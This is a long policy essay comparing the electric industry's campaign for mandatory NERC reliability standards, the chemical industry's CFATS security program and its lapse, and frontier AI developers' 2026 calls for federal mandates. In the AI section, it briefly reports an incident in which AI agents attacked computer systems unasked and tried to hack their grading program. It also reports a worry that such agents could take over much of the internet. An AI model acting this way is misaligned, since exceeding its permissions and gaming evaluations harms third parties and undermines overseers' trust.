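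In 1991 NERC's president wrote to members of Congress and their staff to oppose proposals to put FERC in charge of reliability. He suggested a "NERC Amendment" that would leave oversight with NERC and its regional councils. Congress left the amendment out of the Energy Policy Act of 1992. NERC's board first said that compliance should be mandatory that year, so NERC was trying to keep FERC from taking over before its board had endorsed binding rules. If free-riding had been NERC's only concern, it should have cared less about who enforced the rules.

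Support for self-regulation also came from outside NERC. In 1997 the Secretary of Energy Advisory Board's task force judged self-regulation in the securities business "relatively successful." It thought that, compared with direct regulation, taxpayers would pay less, the people writing technical standards would understand them, and companies would be more likely to obey rules they had helped write. It also warned that a self-regulatory body could focus too narrowly on its own industry's interests, especially on questions of policy rather than engineering.

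The task force had another reason for not letting FERC write the standards. The grid extends into Canada and Mexico, and neither country would want a US agency to set rules for its part. An international body could write standards acceptable to all three countries, and FERC could protect American interests by rejecting a standard or ordering a new one. This is a good argument for a body like NERC, and it does not depend on trusting utilities.

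The task force, though, wanted to prevent any single sector of the industry from dominating the organization, and to require FERC to find that a standard was fairly developed, cost-effective and in the public interest before approving it. Companies other than traditional utilities had "significant concerns" about how NERC represented them. Some power marketers, which buy and resell electricity, had filed a complaint against NERC in 1997, claiming that its rules for labeling transactions allowed utilities to discriminate against competing power.

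NERC spent the next year or so turning this plan into a bill. It led a group of industry stakeholders who agreed on the wording, and its board approved the draft in February 1999. The draft would have made reliability standards mandatory and given one officially designated organization the job of writing them. The participants assumed that organization would be NERC.

In 2005, Section 215 kept this basic design and also required FERC to defer to NERC's technical expertise, which the task force had not proposed. NERC's president, Richard Sergel, said "If you want us to be a dictator, we can be a dictator" in response to some people's doubts that a friendly, consensus-building body could become a strict enforcer.

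### How a reliability standard becomes binding

The industry's influence comes mostly from the procedure for writing a standard:

1. Anyone can send NERC a request for a new or revised standard. FERC can also order NERC to address a specific matter. A committee that the industry's sectors elect oversees the work.
2. The committee appoints a drafting team. Its members are mostly engineers and other specialists from companies that will have to follow the standard.
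3. The team publishes a draft, takes comments from the public and revises the text.
4. Registered voters from ten sectors vote on it. The sectors include transmission owners, generators, power marketers, large and small customers, and government bodies. At least three-quarters of those who signed up for the ballot must take part, and the draft needs two-thirds of the weighted vote.
5. If the draft fails, the team can revise it and hold another vote. If it passes, it goes to NERC's independent board.
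6. If the board adopts the standard, NERC files it with FERC. FERC normally asks for public comments before it decides.
7. FERC approves the standard, which then becomes enforceable, or sends it back to NERC for further work.

The weighting in step four is supposed to stop the largest sectors from outvoting the others. A sector has a weight of 1 if at least ten of its members vote, or 0.1 for each voter if fewer do. That weight is split between yes and no in proportion to its members' votes. But customers and government bodies often cast few votes, and a large utility that owns power lines, runs power plants and sells electricity can vote in several sectors.

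Suppose five sectors of companies that own equipment or trade power each have the full weight of 1, and the other five have so little representation that their weights total 2.5. The combined weight is 7.5, and a standard needs 5 to pass. The five full-weight sectors can pass a standard that everyone else opposes if they vote unanimously. They can also defeat a standard that all the other sectors support by casting just over half of their own votes against it.

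FERC can deal with the second problem by refusing to approve a weak standard, but the first is harder. When voters reject a strict standard, the old one stays in force, or there is no rule at all, and FERC cannot write a replacement. It can order NERC to produce one, but the new draft goes through the same process. In 2010 FERC objected that voters could block standards it had ordered, and NERC then changed its rules so that its board could bypass the voters in such cases.

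FERC has demanded changes to the standards NERC submits. NERC submitted 107 standards for the start of the mandatory system, and in its 2007 order FERC approved 83, told NERC to improve 56 of those, and held back the other 24 until it had more information. In the first cybersecurity standards, the companies had written themselves generous exceptions. NERC's text let them apply the standards according to "reasonable business judgment," and in some places let them accept a risk instead of fixing it. FERC approved the standards in 2008 but ordered NERC to remove this language, which NERC did the following year, after the standards had already taken effect.

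### The 2011 dispute over cybersecurity

By 2011 FERC officials were telling Congress that this procedure was unsuited to urgent cyber threats. It was slow, and its result was hard to predict. It was also public, so attackers could learn where to look from discussions of how to fix a weakness. Committees in both chambers considered bills that would have given the federal government more direct power over grid cybersecurity.

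The utilities' trade associations were willing to accept part of this. They said the government might need to issue emergency orders when an attack was imminent, preferably after consulting the industry. But they wanted to leave less urgent weaknesses to NERC's process and opposed letting FERC set its own requirements for them. They argued that an agency without day-to-day experience of running the grid could order a fix that caused a blackout.

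The utilities were willing to let officials issue emergency orders but not write the standing rules. That looks like an industry protecting its role as rule-writer. If the utilities had worried only that outsiders would make technical mistakes, emergency orders should have alarmed them more, since officials would write those in a hurry. A more innocent explanation is that the government may have secret intelligence about an imminent attack and no time to share it, whereas an ordinary weakness leaves time to consult engineers.

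None of the 2011 bills became law. In December 2015 Congress gave the energy secretary power to issue emergency orders, for up to 15 days at a time, once the president has declared a grid security emergency. FERC still has no power to write a standard. This division of authority is close to what the trade associations had asked for.

### Whether NERC favors incumbents

Macey and colleagues argue that industry control now does harm. In their account, self-regulation tends to work when the industry knows things that regulators don't, its members have reason to police one another fairly, and its interests roughly match the public's. They think the old utility monopolies came reasonably close to meeting these conditions, because the monopolies could recover their reliability costs and each had good reason to watch neighbors whose mistakes could black out its own territory.

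Competition changed this by bringing in companies that the utilities saw as threats. By 2022 independent producers generated about 47 percent of US electricity. Macey and colleagues argue that utilities still dominate NERC and have a financial incentive to keep standards that suit their existing coal, gas and nuclear plants. In their view, NERC has paid too little attention to batteries, flexible demand and other ways of stabilizing a grid with a lot of wind and solar power. They also think other grid bodies use outdated NERC standards to justify market rules that protect fossil fuel plants.

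They accept that expertise is still the best argument for NERC, but say that its experts know older technologies best. NERC also relies on companies for most of its data and modeling, and FERC's duty to defer to NERC makes it harder for outsiders to correct any bias. They would restructure NERC's board and voting body, and give FERC more authority.

A rule that favors incumbents can still be right. Wind and solar output depends on the weather, so a grid that loses its conventional plants too quickly may run short of power on a cold, still night. NERC's chief executive, James Robb, told senators in 2023 that conventional plants were retiring at an "unprecedented rate" and in a disorderly way. Macey and colleagues agree that firm capacity matters but object to how much weight NERC gives it. They also say that NERC is only one of several bodies responsible for the grid's problems, and that FERC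 has recently pushed NERC to do more about renewable energy and extreme weather.

Their argument is mainly about which power plants are needed for a reliable supply, so it applies less to security rules. A requirement to control who can log in to control room computers does not obviously favor coal over wind, although the paperwork may burden a small new company more than a large utility. A bias in the 2020s also doesn't prove that NERC wanted one in 1999, when wind and solar supplied very little of the country's electricity. Utilities then were worried about competition from independent generators and power marketers, and the marketers' complaint of 1997 shows that some of them already suspected NERC of writing rules against them.

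## Which explanation the record supports

The power marketers who complained about NERC in 1997 suspected utilities of using its rules to hold back competitors. A company may back a rule because it burdens competitors more than itself, a strategy economists call raising rivals' costs. This is easy to confuse with a complaint about free-riding, in which a company also wants its competitors to spend more, but only enough to pay their share.

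All the explanations also make predictions about when an industry would ask for a mandate and what it would do after getting one. Congress let the chemical rules lapse in 2023, which gave ACC a chance to abandon the mandate it had asked for.

### How a rule can profit the companies that pay for it

George Stigler, a Chicago economist, argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries generally obtain regulation for their own benefit. A few companies with a lot of money at stake can organize more easily than millions of customers who each lose a little. Stigler wrote that the favors an industry may seek from the state include control over the entry of new competitors.

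In *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983), Steven Salop and David Scheffman showed that a large firm can gain from a rule that costs it money. The firm profits if the rule raises the market price by more than it raises the firm's average cost. The price rises because competitors with higher costs sell less. The large firm doesn't have to drive anyone out of business or sell at a loss first, as it would in a price war.

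Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) describes how Baptists supported bans on Sunday liquor sales for moral reasons, while bootleggers profited because the bans closed their legal competitors for the day. Politicians could give the Baptists' reasons in public and still please the bootleggers. Security rules suit the same strategy because a company that backs one for profit can cite terrorism as its reason.

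Suppose a security rule costs every solvent plant $200,000 a year, whatever its size. One plant sells 100,000 tons a year and another sells 5,000, and both keep selling those amounts under the rule. Some other small plants cut back or close, so the price of solvent rises.

| | Large plant | Small plant |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance cost per ton | $2 | $40 |
| Change in yearly profit if the price rises by $1 a ton | −$100,000 | −$195,000 |
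| Change in yearly profit if the price rises by $5 a ton | +$300,000 | −$175,000 |

The large plant breaks even on the rule if the price rises by $2 a ton and profits if it rises more. The small plant would need a rise of $40 a ton to break even.

Suppose the large plant was already spending its $200,000 under a voluntary code. The rule adds nothing to its costs, so it gains from any rise in price, and the small plant is no better off than before. Profits alone therefore can't show whether the large company wanted to stop free-riding or to burden a rival. The kind of rule it asks for is better evidence. A company that wanted equal treatment should be content with a rule that cost the small plant $2 a ton, or $10,000 a year, whereas one that wanted to burden the small plant should ask for the flat $200,000 and oppose exemptions and lighter tiers.

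### Small companies and the chemical rules

Most of the evidence suggests that small chemical companies' trade bodies supported the rules, which they would probably have fought if ACC had designed them to burden those companies. Occupational Health & Safety's *Chemical Industry Backs DHS' Plant Security Rule* reported that the National Association of Chemical Distributors welcomed the rules of April 2007 alongside ACC. The distributors' president, Christopher Jahn, who later became president of ACC, praised DHS for sorting plants by risk and for its "balanced approach" to preemption. In 2023 the Society of Chemical Manufacturers and Affiliates, which represents makers of specialty chemicals, urged the Senate to renew the program, according to Bulk Transporter's *Congress allows Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards to expire*.

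The distributors, now called the Alliance for Chemical Distribution, were still lobbying to restore the program in May 2025. Their typical member had about 30 employees and $42 million in annual sales, according to Chemical Processing's *Chemical Industry Advocates Converge on Capitol Hill for Security, Tax Reform*.

Rand Paul, the Kentucky senator who blocked renewal, thought the rules hurt small firms. In a floor speech quoted in ICIS's *Senator's opposition ends US chem plant security programme* (2023), he said that big businesses often like regulations because they become "a formidable barrier to new companies." The support of small distributors doesn't fully answer this objection, because many of them had already paid to comply and followed a code of their own, and no trade association represents companies that don't exist yet.

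The flat costs in the solvent example are plausible. The estimate Durbin cited in 2009 comes to roughly $140,000 a year for each high-risk plant. That would be about a third of one percent of sales for an average distributor with one such site, and a tenth of that share for a company with ten times the sales. A warehouse would probably have spent less than a large factory, though, because DHS asked less of lower-risk sites. In *Advocacy Recommends that DHS Assess Small Business Impacts* (2007), the Small Business Administration office that represents small firms within the government asked DHS to study how the draft rules would affect them.

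DHS did give some small users relief. Its *Appendix to Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards* (2007) changed which chemicals, and in what quantities, required a site to fill in the screening form. DHS raised the propane threshold from 7,500 pounds to 60,000, more than farms and restaurants typically keep. It soon also gave farms an indefinite extension on the form. These concessions are weak evidence of ACC's motives, because a farm that heats its barns with propane does not compete with a chemical manufacturer.

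ACC's requests are harder to reconcile with a plan to burden small rivals. Since 2005, it had wanted requirements to vary with risk. In *Sensibly Reforming the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards Program* (2019), it asked a Senate committee to stop DHS from making lower-risk plants check their workers against the federal terrorist watchlist. DHS already required the checks at about 200 plants in the top two risk tiers and was about to extend them to some 3,000 others. ACC said the benefit at those sites was "simply not worth the cost" and proposed making the checks optional there. A company trying to raise its smaller competitors' costs would have welcomed the extension, unless it had too many lower-risk plants of its own.

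In the same statement, ACC made the argument that Durbin had avoided in 2006, saying that the program "levels the playing field" by requiring every establishment to provide a minimum level of security. It also asked DHS to give companies regulatory recognition for taking part in programs like Responsible Care. That request fits the free-riding explanation, because it would have rewarded companies that had paid for a code. It might also have given them a cost advantage if DHS had eased its demands on them.

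ACC's figures for that spending are not very precise. In its June 2019 statement, ACC put its members' investment in security since 2001 at more than $17 billion. Three months later Whelchel, Dow's chief security officer, testified for ACC that it was more than $23 billion (*Protecting and Securing Chemical Facilities from Terrorist Attacks*, 2019). Whelchel's total included transport and computer security, so the two figures may have covered different things.

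One piece of evidence does favor the view that the program was harder on small firms. Brian Harrell, a former senior official at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of DHS that ran the program in its last years, said that only a "very small handful" of companies had ever paid a fine and that they were small businesses (HSToday, *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards Program Expires as Senate Leaves for Summer Recess*). But so few fines can't have affected competition much.

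### Small utilities and independent generators

City-owned utilities and rural cooperatives had more reason than most to resist NERC's mandate, since many had never been under FERC's authority on reliability. The cooperatives' chief engineer had thought contracts would be more flexible than a statute. But when the mandate took effect, NERC's registration criteria generally excluded distribution utilities with a peak demand of 25 megawatts or less, which exempted many small-town utilities. Those utilities mostly served their own territories, so a large utility could not have won many customers by burdening them.

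The utilities' real rivals were independent generators and power marketers, some of them very large. A rule could have put even rivals as large as the utilities at a disadvantage, because a utility with regulated rates might pass its compliance costs on to customers, while a generator selling at market prices could not count on doing so.

But in 2001 the utilities complained that they could no longer pass on their costs. The marketers' 1997 complaint was about rules NERC had written under the voluntary system, when no regulator had to approve them. If the utilities mainly wanted to hurt the marketers, it is odd that they asked for a law that let FERC veto each standard.

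### When the industries asked

If industries asked for binding rules because they feared Congress or the states, the requests should have followed a threat from one of them. If they asked because of free-riding, the requests should have followed a change that made it more attractive to cheat on the voluntary code or left the firms that obeyed it further ahead of the rest.

NERC's board first called for mandatory compliance in 1992, before the western blackouts of 1996 and the Northeast blackout of 2003, so neither disaster prompted the idea. The energy act of 1992 opened wholesale power markets to more competition, and NERC's campaign grew stronger as those markets grew. This fits the free-riding explanation well. But only a year before its first call, NERC had fought off proposals to put FERC in charge. Its board may have called for binding rules partly so that NERC would be the one to enforce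 them.

The timing in the chemical industry is more ambiguous. Durbin's 2005 request came almost four years after the September 11 attacks and the Corzine bill, and four months before New Jersey's order. If fear of the Corzine bill were enough to explain the request, ACC already had reason to press for a milder law in 2001, but it adopted a voluntary code first.

By July 2005, however, ACC's members had almost finished implementing their code. A mandate modeled on it would have cost them little more, while companies that had done nothing would have faced the full cost. The timing therefore seems to support the free-riding account, but it is equally consistent with wanting to raise rivals' costs. The continuing threat of a stricter bill could also explain why ACC wanted the law settled while Congress was still friendly.

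### The lobbying of 2006

The best-known figures on the chemical industry's lobbying campaign come from Greenpeace, which opposed the industry in the dispute. CBS News reported that Greenpeace counted 215 lobbyists who worked on chemical plant security in 2006 and estimated that companies and trade bodies paid them between $16.4 million and $74.5 million. Industry political action committees also gave $8.7 million to candidates in the 2005–2006 election cycle.

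The high end of Greenpeace's estimate of lobbying spending is more than four times the low end, possibly because federal disclosure forms give one total for all the subjects a lobbyist worked on. The estimate also includes spending by oil companies and the US Chamber of Commerce, so it does not show how much ACC spent.

Even $74.5 million would be only about an eighth of what ACC's members had been spending on security in an average year. It was still a lot to spend on one issue, and much of it presumably went toward influencing the content of the law. A lobbyist for the refiners compared the work to a game of "whack-a-mole," in which the industry knocked down provisions as they appeared. This supports the view that companies wanted to shape the rules, but we can't infer from it whether they wanted rules at all, since companies that opposed any mandate would have hired lobbyists too.

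### After the chemical rules lapsed

In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to extend the chemical program by two years. Paul blocked a quick vote in the Senate, and the program's authority ran out on July 27. According to Bloomberg Government's *Chemical Industry Warns of Risks as Congress Lets Rule Lapse*, Paul predicted that "nobody will notice" and doubted that companies would tear down fences they had already built.

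ACC protested the day after the program expired and kept asking for its return. A supporter that had wanted the mandate only to avoid something worse could have let it expire without objecting. By December 2023 ACC was looking for another bill to attach the renewal to. Paul would not lift the block unless lawmakers also accepted an unrelated bill on duplication between federal programs, according to Inside EPA's *Industry Sees Interest In Congress For CFATS Renewal But Hurdles Remain* (2023). By May 2025 Paul chaired the Senate committee responsible for the program, and Chemical Facility Security News' *Industry Still Wants CFATS Back* (2025) called the political problem "mostly insurmountable." Jahn, by then ACC's president, called for the program again that September in *America Can't Afford Chemical Security Gaps* (2025). The program had still not returned by September 2026.

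The refiners also changed their position. Their association did not advocate a law in 2006, but in 2024 its successor, the American Fuel & Petrochemical Manufacturers, joined ACC, the distributors and the fertilizer makers in asking for the program back. Greenwood (2024), in *No end in sight for lapse of US chemical anti-terrorism program*, quotes its head, Chet Thompson, calling the program "effective," "reasonable" and "cost effective." The refiners evidently came to like a rule they had not asked for. By 2023 companies had paid for their fences and cameras, and they knew how DHS would treat them. ACC may have grown fonder of the program in the same way, so its support after 2023 is only indirect evidence of why it wanted a mandate in 2005.

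Harrell gave a less flattering explanation for the industry's loyalty, saying that "the standards never mature, nearly no fines are levied," and compliance costs never rise. The trade groups also told Greenwood that they worried about another federal agency taking over chemical security, and that CISA was the best agency for the job. Their preference for a familiar, fairly gentle regulator supports the view that industry cares a great deal about who makes the rules.

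Fear of state regulation also returned. The day after the lapse, ACC warned of a "patchwork of federal and state regulations," and in January 2024 a Nebraska state senator, Eliot Bostar, introduced a bill on chemical plant security. The bill would have made certain plants in the state follow the federal program's requirements, which were roughly the rules companies said they wanted. The worry was that other states would write different ones. ACC did not say in its statement that the lapse had exposed its members to lawsuits, which is another reason to doubt that they had wanted the mandate for legal protection.

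Without the program, each company decides how much security it needs. ACC's members still have to follow the security requirements of Responsible Care, but Jahn argued that private programs alone could not replace the program. Chemical Facility Security News suggested that plants had kept the cheap and easy measures, but that managers could not justify the expensive ones without the threat of enforcement. If that is right, the free-riding argument also applies after 2023, because companies that still pay for those measures compete with some that have stopped.

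The blog gave no figures, however, and GAO's *Chemical Security*, published in September 2026, reports that CISA has not assessed how the lapse affected security. GAO tried to analyze the program's old inspection records but found them unreliable because CISA no longer maintained them properly. Before the lapse, inspectors were finding faults such as unmonitored alarm systems and missing background checks. By late January 2024, CISA had missed almost 900 inspections.

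Section 215 has no expiry date, so utilities have never had the same opportunity to let their mandate lapse. Their actions since 2007 have mostly concerned who writes the standards.

### Services that only the government can supply

The companies' main complaint about the lapse suggests a motive outside the original four explanations. A chemical company can hire its own guards, but only the government can check a job applicant against the terrorist watchlist. CISA ran a vetting service as part of the chemical program, and companies could either send it workers' names or rely on certain other federal checks.

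ACC, the distributors, the refiners and six individual companies told GAO that losing this service was the biggest security problem the lapse had caused. Greenwood said companies had been submitting about 300 names a day. At that rate, about 54,000 people would have gone unchecked in the first six months of the lapse. CISA officials said the service was continuously vetting about 500,000 people when it ended.

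DHS reported that the checks matched 13 of roughly 500,000 people to the watchlist, or about one in 38,000, and a match does not prove that someone was planning an attack. The service cost CISA about $500,000 a year, not counting what companies spent on collecting the names. These numbers give some support to ACC's doubts in 2019 about checking everyone at lower-risk plants. Still, one employee with access to a large chlorine tank could do enormous harm, so a low rate of matches doesn't make the checks worthless.

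ACC's position also shifted. In 2019 it wanted to make watchlist checks optional at most plants, but in 2023 its spokesman said the most immediate effect of the lapse was the loss of those checks. The two positions are compatible, because ACC had always supported mandatory checks at the riskiest sites. But they suggest that ACC valued access to the list more than the obligation to use it.

GAO recommended in 2026 that CISA find a way for companies to vet workers voluntarily. DHS refused, citing legal, privacy and resource problems, and CISA officials said they lacked explicit authority to restart the old service. For now, a company that wants to vet its workers through CISA has little choice but to lobby for the whole mandate.

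The program also gave companies help they could not easily buy. Inspectors knew individual plants and could put managers in touch with the right officials. One company told GAO that when an illegal campfire spread to its perimeter fence, its CISA contact brought together the police, the fire department, social services and the railroad that owned the land next door. Without the program, some fertilizer companies could not take on new distributors, because those distributors could no longer complete the required federal clearance. In that case, losing the program kept newcomers out of the market, the opposite of what Paul had predicted.

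After the lapse, CISA offered voluntary help, including free site assessments. But its staff for the chemical sector fell from 214 in fiscal year 2024 to 52 in fiscal year 2025, and it cut most of the assessments. Companies told GAO that they no longer knew whom to call.

None of this can explain much about the original request, because CISA's vetting service did not start until 2015, and in 2005 nobody knew whether DHS inspectors would help the plants they visited.

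### How the explanations compare

Free-riding and cost recovery best explain NERC's request, and the wish to keep control of the rules explains the form the law took. For ACC, the best-supported explanations are the threat of a stricter federal bill and the chance to keep regulators away from its chemical processes, while free-riding probably played a smaller part. In both industries, raising rivals' costs is the competitive motive with the weakest support.

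| Motive | Prediction | Chemical industry | Electric industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping free-riding | Firms that follow the code want everyone covered, and competitors save money by ignoring it | Some support: ACC wanted outsiders covered, but most were not its members' competitors | Strong support: the campaign grew with competition, and some companies broke rules to save money |
| Raising rivals' costs | Small or new competitors resist, and large firms oppose exemptions | Little support: small firms' associations backed the rules, and ACC sought lighter duties for lower-risk plants | Little support: marketers complained about NERC's rules, but the law gave FERC a veto over them |
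| Avoiding state laws | Requests follow state laws and depend on a federal ceiling | Some support: ACC fought for a ceiling but backed the rules without one | No support: the states helped to write the bill |
| Avoiding a stricter federal bill | Requests follow a threat and fade when it does | Good support for 2005–2006, but ACC kept asking after 2023 | Explains the voluntary system of 1968 better than the later campaign |
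| Legal protection | Industry seeks limits on lawsuits and complains when it loses them | Little support: ACC asked for secrecy, not limits on damages | Little support: NERC still backed the bill as antitrust protection shrank |
| Recovering costs | Support is strongest where regulators set prices | Does not apply: companies sell at market prices | Good support: the 2005 law let transmission owners recover compliance costs |
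| Shaping the rules | Industry backs a mandate but resists losing control over its content | Strong support: ACC never accepted federal control of chemical processes | Strong support: NERC sought the job of writing standards, and utilities resisted giving it to FERC |
| Access to government services | Industry wants a service that it cannot buy elsewhere | Good support after 2015, but it cannot explain the 2005 request | No sign of this motive in NERC's campaign |

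## Whether AI developers want to level costs or burden rivals

Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have begun to ask for mandates much as ACC and NERC did. Two of them, OpenAI and Anthropic, each published a proposal for binding federal rules in June 2026. They argue that competition pushes companies to take risks that no company can remove just by being careful itself. Critics suspect they want rules that would hurt competitors, especially developers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters (weights) anyone can download.

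Both companies have changed what they ask for, in opposite directions. In 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for a federal license for the most powerful models. OpenAI's current proposal, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), is milder. It would require a federal evaluation of the most capable models before release, but the evaluators could not "approve or block deployments." Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, explained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the company backed transparency laws in 2025 because the risks had been hard to pin down. By June 2026 he wanted rules like those for aircraft, with government power to block or reverse the release of an unsafe model.

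### What developers do voluntarily

The two companies already do much of what they want to make compulsory. OpenAI points out that frontier developers adopted voluntary White House commitments and let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal office, evaluate models before release. They have also signed a European code of practice and worked with the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute. In 2026 the White House added a voluntary program for companies to submit models for cybersecurity testing up to 30 days before release, according to the law firm King & Spalding.

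Some of these practices are now law in a few states. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI rules by the Washington research institute CSIS, reports that the state measures that passed were modest and mirrored industry practice, while stricter ones failed. Such a mandate costs little to a company that already complies. ACC's members were in the same position in 2005, when they had nearly finished carrying out their own code.

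Anthropic has gone further than the laws require. In September 2026 it promised to admit "embedded evaluators," outsiders with the same kind of access as employees, who would check its safety practices and report incidents, and by November it had begun working with them. It has also published figures on how much of its AI research AI performs, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

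In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different voluntary rule, under which each company would stop at common limits until it could better understand and monitor its models. The limits would rest partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), responded with Anthropic's own figures but warned that loss had drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss doesn't reflect the second stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, so a company could stay under the limit while its models kept improving.

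Outsiders have trouble judging how well companies keep such promises, because the companies control most of the evidence. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR published its main conclusions freely, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information "that could accelerate other AI developers." It had kept its promise of access, but its concern about competitors prevented the public from checking METR's reasoning. A mandate wouldn't necessarily change this, since both companies' proposals would let developers redact trade secrets.

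Some safety practices have failed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) describes an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems without being asked to and tried to hack the program grading their work. He says less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. These incidents don't prove that either company broke a promise, because a company can run every test it promised and still miss a danger. The outside checks in ACC's code had the same gap. ARI, a group that advocates AI safeguards, complained in 2026 that no law or proposal required a developer's practices to be adequate to the risks.

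Developers also differ over whether to release model weights. OpenAI has released an open-weight model, but Anthropic has not. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, releases the weights of its best models but also considers safety. Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro, it deliberately reduced the model's ability to write working exploits, programs that break into computers, according to a company announcement reported by Maier (2026) in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*.

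### What it costs to protect the weights

A thief who copies a model's weights gets the model without paying to train it, and can then try to remove its safeguards. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes requiring large developers to protect their whole development environment against hackers and disloyal employees, regularly attack their own defenses, and tell the government what kinds of weakness they find. OpenAI's narrower proposal covers only unreleased weights.

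Neither company gave a cost for this. Some of the money goes to security staff, equipment and outside testers, but the loss of research time could matter more. Researchers work with the weights every day, and controls on who may open or copy a file slow them down.

If these controls take half an hour, or one-sixteenth, of each researcher's eight-hour day, a year's work takes about 24 days longer. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the best open-weight model 93 days behind the leading closed models on December 3, 2026, so the controls would use up about a quarter of that lead in a year. The true figure could be much lower, because entering passwords doesn't slow down a long training run.

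A developer has its own reasons to accept some of the cost of security, since stolen weights could give a competitor the developer's most valuable product. It has less reason to pay to protect everyone else. If criminals used a stolen model to attack hospitals, the hospitals would suffer most of the damage. Chemical companies had a similar reason to spend too little on protecting their neighbors.

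A weight-security rule would also do little to burden open-weight developers, because they don't need to protect weights they have already published from theft. Most of the burden would fall on closed developers such as Anthropic, which asked for the rule.

### The case that careful companies lose ground

Amodei gave the fullest version of the free-riding argument in his September essay. He described a commercial "race to the bottom" that makes AI's risks worse, and proposed slowing how quickly models improve. Anthropic would admit embedded evaluators on its own, and Amodei asked governments to make other developers do the same. But he said that limiting the pace of progress would require coordination across the industry, and that some of this coordination would be legal only with government support.

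Employees of competing companies have made a similar argument. In July 2026, 1,324 people at frontier AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to control the pace of automated AI development. The software developer Simon Willison reported that they were worried about intense competitive pressure. The signers included Amodei and Pachocki, who work for direct competitors. Many signers probably own shares in their employers and so have a financial interest, but a statement signed by employees of rival companies is hard to explain as one company's attempt to burden another.

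Slowing down alone could be very expensive. If a developer with a three-month lead halves its pace while its nearest competitor continues at full speed, the competitor gains half a month every month and catches up in six. This assumes that the competitor can keep up its pace without copying the leader, which may not be true. If both companies slow down equally, the gap stays the same. Amodei wrote that coordination would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage." This corresponds to the case in the earlier two-firm example where both firms would be better off under a mandate but each would be tempted to cheat.

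AI developers can more credibly claim to face this problem than ACC's members could, because ACC's members did not compete with most of the sites outside their association. AI developers sell similar services to the same customers, so a company that skips a month of safety testing can release its model a month earlier and win business with it.

One developer's failure can also hurt the others, just as one utility's failure can hurt others on the power grid. Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet, which would damage uninvolved companies. A scandal at one developer could also lead to restrictions on all of them. In June 2026 the Trump administration in effect restricted the deployment of Anthropic's most capable models and asked OpenAI to hold back a new one. ARI called this a "de facto frontier AI licensing scheme."

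There is much less evidence that careful companies have lost ground. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wrote that Anthropic had at many points given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. The same essay says caution can also benefit a company. Recruits choose Anthropic for its responsible practices and tell the companies they turned down, which then take more interest in those practices. Customers and the press sometimes have the same effect. If this works as well as Amodei thinks, careful companies lose less overall than the race to the bottom implies.

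Karpf (2026) observed in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, had been profitable for two quarters in a row, and was beating OpenAI. Publishing safety reports had evidently not ruined it. But testing and reporting cost far less than halving the pace of research, so we can infer little from Anthropic's success about what slowing down would cost. Its lead also gives it a commercial reason to want a limit on the pace of research, since a limit that binds every company protects the leader.

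### The July 2026 dispute over open weights

The charge that AI developers want to burden competitors grew much louder in July 2026, after Moonshot released Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that performed nearly as well as the best American ones. Reports followed that US officials might ban American companies from using Chinese open-weight models.

OpenAI and Anthropic were both warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models at the time. According to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*, critics including David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, said that scrutiny of open models could amount to regulatory capture. They argued that rules written in the name of safety could entrench the largest companies by making it harder for others to release models. The closed developers stood to gain from that scrutiny whatever their motives.

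On July 24 a group of companies and investors defended open weights in Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The first signers included Microsoft, Meta, IBM and the investment firms Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator. They argued that open models let customers avoid dependence on one supplier, keep prices down, and allow outside researchers to find and fix weaknesses. They warned against "premature restrictions on open models that stifle competition." They also admitted that a developer loses control of weights after releasing them, and that people can modify a model in ways that are hard to trace or reverse.

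These companies had money at stake too. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who wants to run a model, and startup investors want their companies to have cheap AI. A financial interest doesn't make their arguments or Anthropic's warnings wrong.

OpenAI and Google signed the letter within days, and Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) described Anthropic as the most prominent holdout. In a statement at the end of July, Anthropic replied that it had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models." Amodei wrote in the statement that banning American businesses from using them would protect US AI companies from competition without stopping criminals or hostile governments, and that such protection had never been his goal. He wanted mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and an exemption for less capable ones from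 startups and universities. He did not accept the letter's claim that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. He thought a model might help someone make a dangerous virus quickly, while a vaccine or treatment would take years.

OpenAI's reply was friendlier to the open-weight camp. A spokesperson told Axios that open source was part of "democratizing access" and that China's progress was "not an argument against openness." The company wanted a national framework for evaluating new models quickly, but had not explained how open models would fit into it. In its June proposal, OpenAI had also said safety rules should not lock "today's industry structure into law."

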